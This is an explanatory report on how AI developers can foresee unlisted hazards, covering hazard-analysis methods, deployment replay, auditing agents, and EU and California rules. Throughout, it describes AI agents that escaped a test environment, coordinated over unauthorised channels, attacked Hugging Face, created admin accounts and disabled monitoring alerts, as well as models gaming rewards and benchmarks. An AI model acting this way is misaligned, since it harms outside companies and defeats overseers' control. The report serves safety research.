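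| Mylius | An agent uses file storage to keep information after somebody resets its memory | Agents left notes for other agents on a shared service | Partial, since his agent was writing to itself |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Agents work faster than staff can detect a problem and intervene | OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack had ended | Good, though staff had missed earlier chances to stop the tests |
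| Carlucci and colleagues | Safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | The models got past the controls | Good, but it would fit most incidents in which a safeguard gave way |

The hazard lists and the incident reports sometimes use very similar wording. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as having "communicated through unauthorized channels", which nearly matches the hazard Mylius listed. Both analyses had therefore named the general kind of event.

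The published hazard lists did not include the number of agents. Mylius's diagram has one working agent and a copy that monitors it and might collude with it. Carlucci and colleagues put a single agent in their control structure. In July, hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved the same results.

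The analyses also covered a different setting from the incidents. Mylius left out pre-deployment testing, and Carlucci and colleagues took their safeguards from companies' descriptions of their internal coding agents. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had much the same gap, since it had focused on internal coding and less on research work such as the July test.

Neither study focused on harm to another company. Mylius listed six losses, all to the developer. One was being sued, which happened to OpenAI in November, although he didn't link that loss to unauthorised channels. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept to the developer's losses and mentioned wider harm only where it was relevant. An STPA team that had counted Hugging Face among the stakeholders would have listed different losses.

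The agents' skill is a less clear omission. The closest entries in the two lists do not mention the ability to find unknown weaknesses in software, but OpenAI was running the test to measure that ability. The company knew this was an open question, so the incident is not a clear example of an unforeseen capability. However, OpenAI had not expected so many agents to combine their skills outside the test.

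The agents' motive was to cheat on a test, a long-standing problem in AI research that OpenAI had studied extensively. But only an unusually imaginative team would have written down that agents might attack another company to learn about a check that didn't exist. In STPA, the motive would belong in a loss scenario, where it could have helped by suggesting a simple precaution, removing impossible tasks from the test. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 22% of tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other.

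### Problems with the comparison

The fourth entry in the table is so broad that it fits almost any case of a model getting past a safeguard, since somebody can nearly always say afterwards that the safeguard didn't match the model. Its success in July is therefore weak evidence of foresight. The entry was still useful beforehand, because a company could have used it to look for a mismatch.

Long lists gain credit in a similar way. Suppose that each hazard on a list has a 10% chance of fitting any given incident merely because its wording is loose, independently of the others. A list of 18 hazards, the number in Mylius's study, then has a chance of

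$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

of containing at least one that fits. For the eight hazards of Carlucci and colleagues, the chance is about 0.57. The 10% is invented, but even a much lower figure would produce frequent matches once there are many incidents to compare.

Hindsight makes this worse, because anyone who draws up such a comparison knows what happened and looks for entries that resemble it. The table in Mylius's paper lists four of his 18 hazards: an agent sends sensitive data outside, creates unauthorised channels, hides sensitive data in harmless-looking output, or installs a backdoor. A generous reader could match at least three of these to what happened in July, since the agents also moved one of OpenAI's secret keys to an outside site and created administrator accounts for themselves. A strict reader might accept only the unauthorised channels, because Mylius was concerned with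 theft of the developer's code and the agents in July were trying to pass a test.

A team that listed 500 hazards would probably have included the July attack, but no company could have prepared for all 500. Judging a list therefore requires knowing how many of its entries have occurred, how many haven't, and how many the company prevented. Nobody has published those counts for either analysis.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack, which he considers "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. But Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and one of the outside investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it surprised them.

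An attack by 700 agents was hard to predict from a list written in 2025, but by early July 2026 anyone who knew about the previous weeks could easily have predicted another escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as showing that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. A fair judgement would still require knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Staff who stopped a test after every alert would have caught this incident, but they might also have stopped a lot of ordinary work.

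### What OpenAI had identified and what it changed

OpenAI had already identified the general risk, since its controls for the test environment were meant to address unauthorised network activity, forbidden destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. Its report does not describe using HAZOP, failure mode analysis or STPA to identify these problems, though the company may have used one and left it out because the report focuses on technical lessons. However, Mylius found in 2025 that the developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

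A systematic study might have asked how one agent's use of a shared service could affect another agent, a path that a diagram of one agent and its controls leaves out. A better list might still not have prevented the attack. By the end of May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet, but OpenAI writes that the messages and their significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response when they repaired the service in July. For those leaders, the hazard was an unknown known. A more imaginative team couldn't have fixed that, because the leaders needed a report from colleagues who had already seen the hazard.

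The repair also shows the difference between fixing a weakness and fixing a mismatch. In early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness its agents had used, and about a day after the tests resumed, agents got out through another one. Under the constraints that Carlucci and colleagues derive from their mismatch hazard, the company would have had to keep the model off until it had validated new safeguards against the model's capabilities, which by then included finding new weaknesses.

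After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and announced changes to security, monitoring, training and incident response. Several of these changes address gaps that Carlucci and colleagues had found in the public record. Their plan for a generic developer named nobody with the power to pull back a model in use, and OpenAI now intends to specify who may pause activity or isolate a system. They had also warned about shutdowns that come too late. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. These similarities don't show that OpenAI used their analysis. OpenAI's plan relies on testing, audits and monitoring to find new problems, and doesn't include a structured hazard study.

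OpenAI then tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded events of July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This test has the same weakness as the comparison of lists, because the engineers knew what had happened when they expanded the system. A case in September is better evidence, although the event was of a familiar kind. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

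According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring itself. Relying more on monitoring to control another hazard makes this one more serious, so the hazard list needs revising after each new safeguard as well as each new model. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

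### A fair test

To test whether structured methods can foresee hazards, researchers would have to record their lists before the incidents happen. Each team would study the same system shortly before its release and deposit its complete list with an outside body. Publishing the lists immediately could help attackers, but the body could publish a digital fingerprint of each file so anyone could later check that nobody had altered it.

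The entries must be specific enough to be wrong. "Something goes wrong with private data" would fit almost any problem with the office assistant, whereas "the assistant gives an outsider a home address that isn't in the database" would fit very few. Teams could use a standard form to record who acts, what they do, who is harmed, and how likely this is within a year. They could still include broad hazards, but scorers would judge those separately.

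With probabilities, hazards that don't occur can be counted without treating each one as a mistake. If a team gives ten hazards a 10% chance each, about one should happen within the year. Even if the estimates are right and the hazards are independent, there is a 35% chance that none does ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$), so one year without any of them is only weak evidence against the estimates. The company would also have to report near misses and attempts that its safeguards blocked. Otherwise a team would lose credit whenever the company prevented a hazard by acting on the team's warning.

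Because hazard lists vary with the analysts, a trial with one team per method would measure differences between teams as much as differences between methods. A useful trial would have several teams for each method, and several more that spent the same number of hours discussing the system without any method.

Outsiders would then match the lists to the incidents under rules written in advance, without knowing which team produced which list. They should also score decoys, plausible incidents that never happened, written by somebody who hasn't seen the lists. If a list fits 16 of 20 real incidents and 14 of 20 decoys, nearly all of its apparent success comes from loose wording. A list that fits 12 of the real incidents and 2 of the decoys is much better evidence of foresight.

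The scorers also need a full record of incidents, which is probably the hardest part to arrange. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing. The company reported these cases itself, they are not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the complaint. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public, again according to the complaint. If so, anyone who scored a list against the public cases would have missed about two-thirds of the record and seen only the cases OpenAI chose to publish.

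Outside investigators can reduce this problem, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, which excluded the early signs in May, and could remove confidential information from their report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. METR wants future investigations to cover training as well, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Because the two accounts of July still differ on the motive, scorers would need at least some of that work to judge whether a list had named the right cause.

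A first trial doesn't have to wait for the next release. It could use the lists from before July 2026, which their makers can't adapt to what followed. Eighty cases would also be a much better sample than one famous attack, even if many of them share a cause. The researchers would need all 18 of Mylius's hazards, not just the four in his table, and OpenAI would have to give the scorers the cases it hasn't published.

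## Open-ended testing, and what laws and company policies require

Any list of hazards that a team writes before a release will leave some out, and people will find those only by running the system and watching what it does. Car makers have a standard for organising that search, ISO 21448, which covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken. The industry calls this area the safety of the intended functionality. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions.

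### The car makers' scheme

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a car without a fault can still be dangerous because its requirements are incomplete or its technology has limits. For example, nobody may have specified what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light, or its camera may fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers call the circumstance that exposes the weakness, such as the low sun, a triggering condition.

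Under the standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the scenarios are already known and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. The examples in this table are invented.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | Following a van on a dry motorway | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
| Engineers don't know the scenario | A horse-drawn cart pulls out, and the car happens to brake correctly | A polished tanker reflects the road, and the car steers towards the reflection |

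This grid looks similar to the one of known and unknown risks for the office assistant, but its columns show how the car behaves, whether or not anybody knows it. The office assistant's columns showed whether anybody had established the facts.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes hazard identification as moving a scenario on this grid from unknown and dangerous to known and dangerous, and mitigation as then moving it to known and safe. Engineers can assess known dangerous scenarios one by one, but they can't do that with scenarios nobody has thought of. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard therefore calls for statistical evidence that the risk from the unknown ones is low enough.

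A simple version of the statistics shows what such evidence costs. Suppose a car meets an unknown dangerous scenario with probability $p$ in each kilometre, and test cars drive $n$ kilometres without meeting one. The chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million kilometres, the cars therefore have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a single case. Those kilometres must also resemble the ones customers will drive, since 3 million kilometres of dry motorway show little about snow.

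*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for judging the remaining risk, so distance isn't the only kind of evidence. One method is to vary the details of a scenario, such as speeds and distances, systematically or at random to look for dangerous combinations. Before release, the maker must also plan how it will monitor cars on the road. Useful signals include emergency reactions by the system and unexpected takeovers by the driver. If monitoring reveals a hazard, the maker can evaluate the risk again.

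### What carries over to general-purpose models

Most of this bookkeeping would suit an AI developer. The standard starts from harm that occurs without a fault, as in the office case, and it treats shrinking the unknown dangerous group as work that continues for as long as the product is in use.

The statistics are harder to transfer because they depend on how often each situation occurs. Reichenbächer and Hipp, who work at Mercedes-Benz, and Bringmann are developing a way to measure this for driving. They break recorded drives into elements such as "a car cuts in, then brakes" and describe each with equations for speed and position. They still consider it an open question how best to represent the way all these quantities vary together. So the distribution of driving situations isn't fully measured either, but it can be, because traffic consists of a limited number of kinds of road user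 moving through space.

Conversations with a language model can't be described by a few physical quantities, and the mix of conversations changes when the model does. Nobody asked last year's office assistant where a photograph was taken, because it couldn't have answered. By contrast, drivers don't encounter new kinds of junction when their car's software improves. Some users also look for weaknesses on purpose. A violent former partner may try fifty ways of asking for an address, so a request that is extremely rare in ordinary use may be certain to occur at least once.

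The reasoning about exposure does work for hazards that already have a name. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, and such requests made up about 0.14% of a public collection of conversations. The result is

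$$(1-0.951)\times 0.0014 \approx 0.00007,$$

or about 7 in every 100,000 requests. For an ability nobody has thought of, both numbers are missing.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried simulating a model's deployment before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and use how often each listed kind occurs as a forecast. After the release, they count again in real traffic.

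The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7 of 13. But on the researchers' main measure of accuracy, the replay did no better overall for GPT-5.4 than assuming every rate would stay the same.

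Williams and colleagues report that the replay audit would also have caught an unlisted behaviour before GPT-5.1's release: "calculator hacking", a new way in which the model gamed its training rewards. This result is in hindsight, because the researchers already knew about the behaviour. Even so, they underestimated how often it would occur in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the tools respond. Engineers may be able to fix these differences.

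The calculation for test cars also applies here. The lowest rate that Williams and colleagues counted as detectable for a new misbehaviour was about 0.003%. At that rate, a sample needs about $3/0.00003 = 100{,}000$ replies to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. If the audit recognises only half the cases it reads, the sample has to be twice as large.

A larger sample can't reveal capabilities that appear only in traffic the sample leaves out. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files because of technical limits, along with business customers and companies that build on the model directly. No sample size would therefore have revealed the office assistant's ability to work out addresses from photographs. External researchers can try the same method on public conversations, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts, but those collections also have gaps.

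A related OpenAI method searches conversations after a model's release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and assess whether the model caused it. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in such conversations as in others. The method doesn't specify in advance which faults the judges should look for. Their findings included a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows after an ambiguous request, and an assistant that ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help.

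This method depends on the user being unhappy. A user who asks for a former partner's address and receives it has no complaint, and the woman who lives there isn't part of the conversation. In one of Sheahan's own cases, an assistant helped write a message asking somebody for a gift card, which may have been a romance scam. The judges noticed only because the user's messages mentioned distress, and Sheahan calls the discovery a fortunate catch.

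### Testers and auditing agents

Finding abilities that rarely appear in ordinary use requires deliberate testing. In open-ended testing, human testers try things on the model without a list of target behaviours, then note and follow up whatever surprises them. How far they get depends on who they are and how long they have. An engineer might spend a week on hidden instructions in emails, while a worker from a women's shelter might upload a photograph of her kitchen window on the first morning.

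Human testers are slow, so developers also use auditing agents. The best known is Petri, from Anthropic. A person writes a short "seed instruction" describing a type of situation. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the setting, including any tool results, while the model under test responds. A third model scores the conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started from the 181 seeds supplied with Petri 2.0 and allowed the auditor up to 30 turns per audit. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri has 38 default scoring scales, and its makers value speed and breadth in finding behaviour for people to review.

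Much like a HAZOP guide word, a seed sets the region in which the auditor searches, and the auditor supplies the details. An audit can therefore find a behaviour that nobody predicted, but it is unlikely to reach a kind of situation that no seed describes. "An employee asks the assistant about a customer's photograph" would be an excellent seed for the office, but writing it takes most of the imagination needed to find the hazard.

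The results also depend on the auditor. *When No Benchmark Exists* repeats a finding by Petri's makers that a weak auditor limits what the audit can bring out, and that absolute scores are unstable across seeds, although comparisons between models remain informative. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether auditors do better with more background. Auditors given a real codebase sometimes brought out less of the target behaviour, and showing them the model's past conversations had no convincing benefit.

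A model may also recognise an invented setting as a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) addresses this by starting from a real coding session. The researchers cut the session off partway, let the auditor steer the next few turns, and judged only what the model did after the cut. They were looking for agents that do more than the user asked. Each model had its own weak spot, and only Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 showed a pattern of defying stated policy. The researchers had chosen the kind of behaviour to look for, but they learned how the models differed from the search itself.

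It is easier to measure how much such auditors miss when somebody knows what there is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours and had auditing agents look for them. The agent succeeds only if it names the particular behaviour, so "the model is biased" doesn't count. This resembles EPRI's test with an undisclosed accident. The task is easier than testing before release, because in at least one set-up the instructions tell the auditor that the model has a planted behaviour, while a tester who has found nothing in a new model can't tell whether to keep looking.

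### A search that found an unlisted flaw

The clearest report of a search for misbehaviour without a predefined list is *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which used records of what agents had already done. Most automated monitoring relies on rules or AI judges that look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the paper gives an example of this failing. On one coding test, some agents had looked up the correct answer in the project's version history. When the researchers showed one of these lookups to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the action as "a routine investigation step", and it identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the trick.

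Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of agents. It splits each agent's record into single actions and has a language model summarise each action without the details of the particular task, so that the same kind of step in two projects gets a similar summary. It then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. For each point $p$ on the map, the tool calculates how much more common such actions are in group $g$ than in the other groups on average:

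$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of the group's actions around that point and $K$ is the number of groups. The map shows high values in red. A person clicks on a few actions in the red areas and decides whether they are a problem.

The researchers searched more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tests. In one of them, Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the test's designers removed from a project. A red cluster for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, consisted of actions that read the project's history, where the removed code was still available. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the test's maintainers fixed it, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Every score in the comparison is consistent with a set of 16 tasks, so those four drops come to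 two tasks each, and some of that could be chance.

The other two searches tested whether the tool would lead a reviewer to flaws that people had already reported. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case.

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (new flaw) | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (unsolvable tasks, which agents can pass only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
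| SWE-bench, one model's results (answers left in the project history) | 3 | 29 |

For each discovery, the researchers read for less than ten minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions. This leaves out the resources needed to run the agents and have models process 63,000 actions, and the readers had built the tool themselves. Even so, it is very little human effort compared with an eight-hour workshop. The Commit0 row is also a little embarrassing for the field. Someone reading that model's actions at random would have found the flaw at about the sixth, so one reason nobody had found it is probably that hardly anybody was reading them.

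Hodoscope finds behavior that distinguishes the models being compared. If every model had exploited Commit0 equally often, the difference would have been close to zero everywhere and the map would have shown nothing. The office company could avoid this problem by comparing the assistant before and after each update. But the tool examines actions such as searches and commands, and an assistant that works out an address while drafting a reply takes the same actions as one that doesn't. Hodoscope's summaries also leave out the details of each task, which could hide the difference.

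### From a surprise to an entry in the record

A finding is of little use until it changes what people check next. Zhong and colleagues gave AI judges descriptions of the cheating the researchers had found, and the weaker judges became better at telling cheating from honest work, by up to 6.5 percentage points on a standard measure. Williams and colleagues add each new kind of misbehaviour to their list with instructions for counting it. They then keep those instructions fixed so that the counts before and after release are comparable.

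Suppose an employee in the office notices an address in a draft and can't find it in the database. The company's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The assistant stated a customer's address that isn't in the database |
| Conditions | A photograph taken beside a window; the model version in use that week |
| General form | The assistant deduces private facts from attachments |
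| Immediate limit | The assistant may draft replies to outsiders but not send them |
| Parts of the study to reopen | Every function that reads an attachment or writes to an outsider; the rules on who may receive what |
| Test for later versions | 50 photographs with known locations, and the same number of receipts and letters |

The third row matters most. A description as narrow as "recognises views from windows" would lead the team to fix the problem with photographs but not with scanned receipts, and one as broad as "knows too much" would be impossible to test. After filling in this row, the team can add the new function to its HAZOP, which may produce further suspicions for the testers to check.

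This loop has no natural end, though testers can use the share of findings that are new as a rough rule for when to stop. It starts again with each new model and each new tool the company gives the assistant.

### How few benchmarks look for the unforeseen

Most published tests have little to do with open-ended testing or with legal and company requirements. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) using the grid of known and unknown risks.

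| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed prompts that try to make a model say something toxic |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | Automated searches for new ways round a model's refusals |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Problems that researchers in other fields have documented, such as unfamiliar data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | Searches for behaviour that nobody had anticipated |

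One of the last two papers used language models to write many new tests. The other put several agents in the same setting and watched how they affected each other. Between them, they found problems such as herding among agents and abilities that get worse as models grow.

The imbalance arises partly because a benchmark needs fixed questions and a way to mark the answers, so its designers usually have to know what they are looking for. A benchmark built around a surprise soon tests for a known risk. The count doesn't include tools such as Petri and Hodoscope, which search without a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't show that only two groups of researchers have looked for the unforeseen. By this count, though, good benchmark scores, which companies like to publish, are almost entirely about risks that somebody had already listed. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of what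 they leave out.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a search. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Measure 2.1, a developer compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model, starting from five broad types such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. It must take into account outside research, what it knows about the model and similar ones, incidents and near misses, and information from the authorities. It then works out which of these risks are systemic. Whatever the result, it must also cover four named risks:

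- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes scenarios for each risk it has identified.

The Code's requirement for open-ended testing is in Measure 3.2, which covers the analysis of risks already on the list. Developers' evaluations must include such testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The stated purpose is to understand the listed risk better. A team that finds something unrelated while testing for cyberattacks should still consider it for the list, since Measure 2.1 covers relevant information about the model. But no measure requires developers to do open-ended testing to draw up the list.

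The Code gives more guidance on resources than on method. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and developers must, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators as well as their own. Its suggested methods for monitoring a model after release include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults and talks with the people affected. Following the Code is optional, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission.

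The home address would probably fall outside these rules, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. But privacy is among the Code's examples, so a developer whose model exposes addresses in a million offices might have to consider that risk. The office company has no duties under this part of the Code, which applies only to those who supply the model.

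California's SB 53 is narrower. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

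Large developers must publish a framework covering ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, and the response to serious incidents. None of the ten requires a search for hazards that nobody has listed. The word "foreseeable" may not excuse developers from looking, because a risk can be foreseeable even if the company never thought of it, and a court might have to decide what a careful developer would have found. Whether a risk was foreseeable can be disputed, as with the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's attorney general calls foreseeable. The law may also help indirectly, because developers must describe how they draw on national and international standards, and a future standard that called for structured hazard studies would give them something definite to adopt. From 2027, the state will also publish yearly summaries of reported incidents,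 from which one developer could learn about a hazard that another has already met.

### What companies have promised

Bengio and colleagues list threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting among the risk management practices emerging beyond legal requirements. In threat modelling, a team works out how a particular harm could come about, so it can find new routes to a harm already on the list. Incident reporting can reveal a new hazard, but only after an incident.

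Companies' own safety frameworks contain even less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On finding unknown risks, all 12 scored between 0% (not mentioned) and 10% (barely acknowledged). Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggest that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process meant to find them. Overall scores were also low, but less so, ranging from 8% to 34% with a median of 18%.

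These scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more than its framework says. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended testing by people in 2022, but they gave no credit for it because the current framework didn't commit the company to continuing. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies, and their criteria follow a risk management scheme that SaferAI researchers helped to write. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. None of this is likely to explain why every company scored near zero, since it is fairly easy to check whether a document describes a process for finding unknown risks.

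The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34%, the highest overall, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company published a separate compliance framework that December and a third version of the policy in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues scored neither. OpenAI also described its replay of old conversations and its AI judges in research publications rather than in its framework, so it could stop using either without breaking a promise made in the framework.
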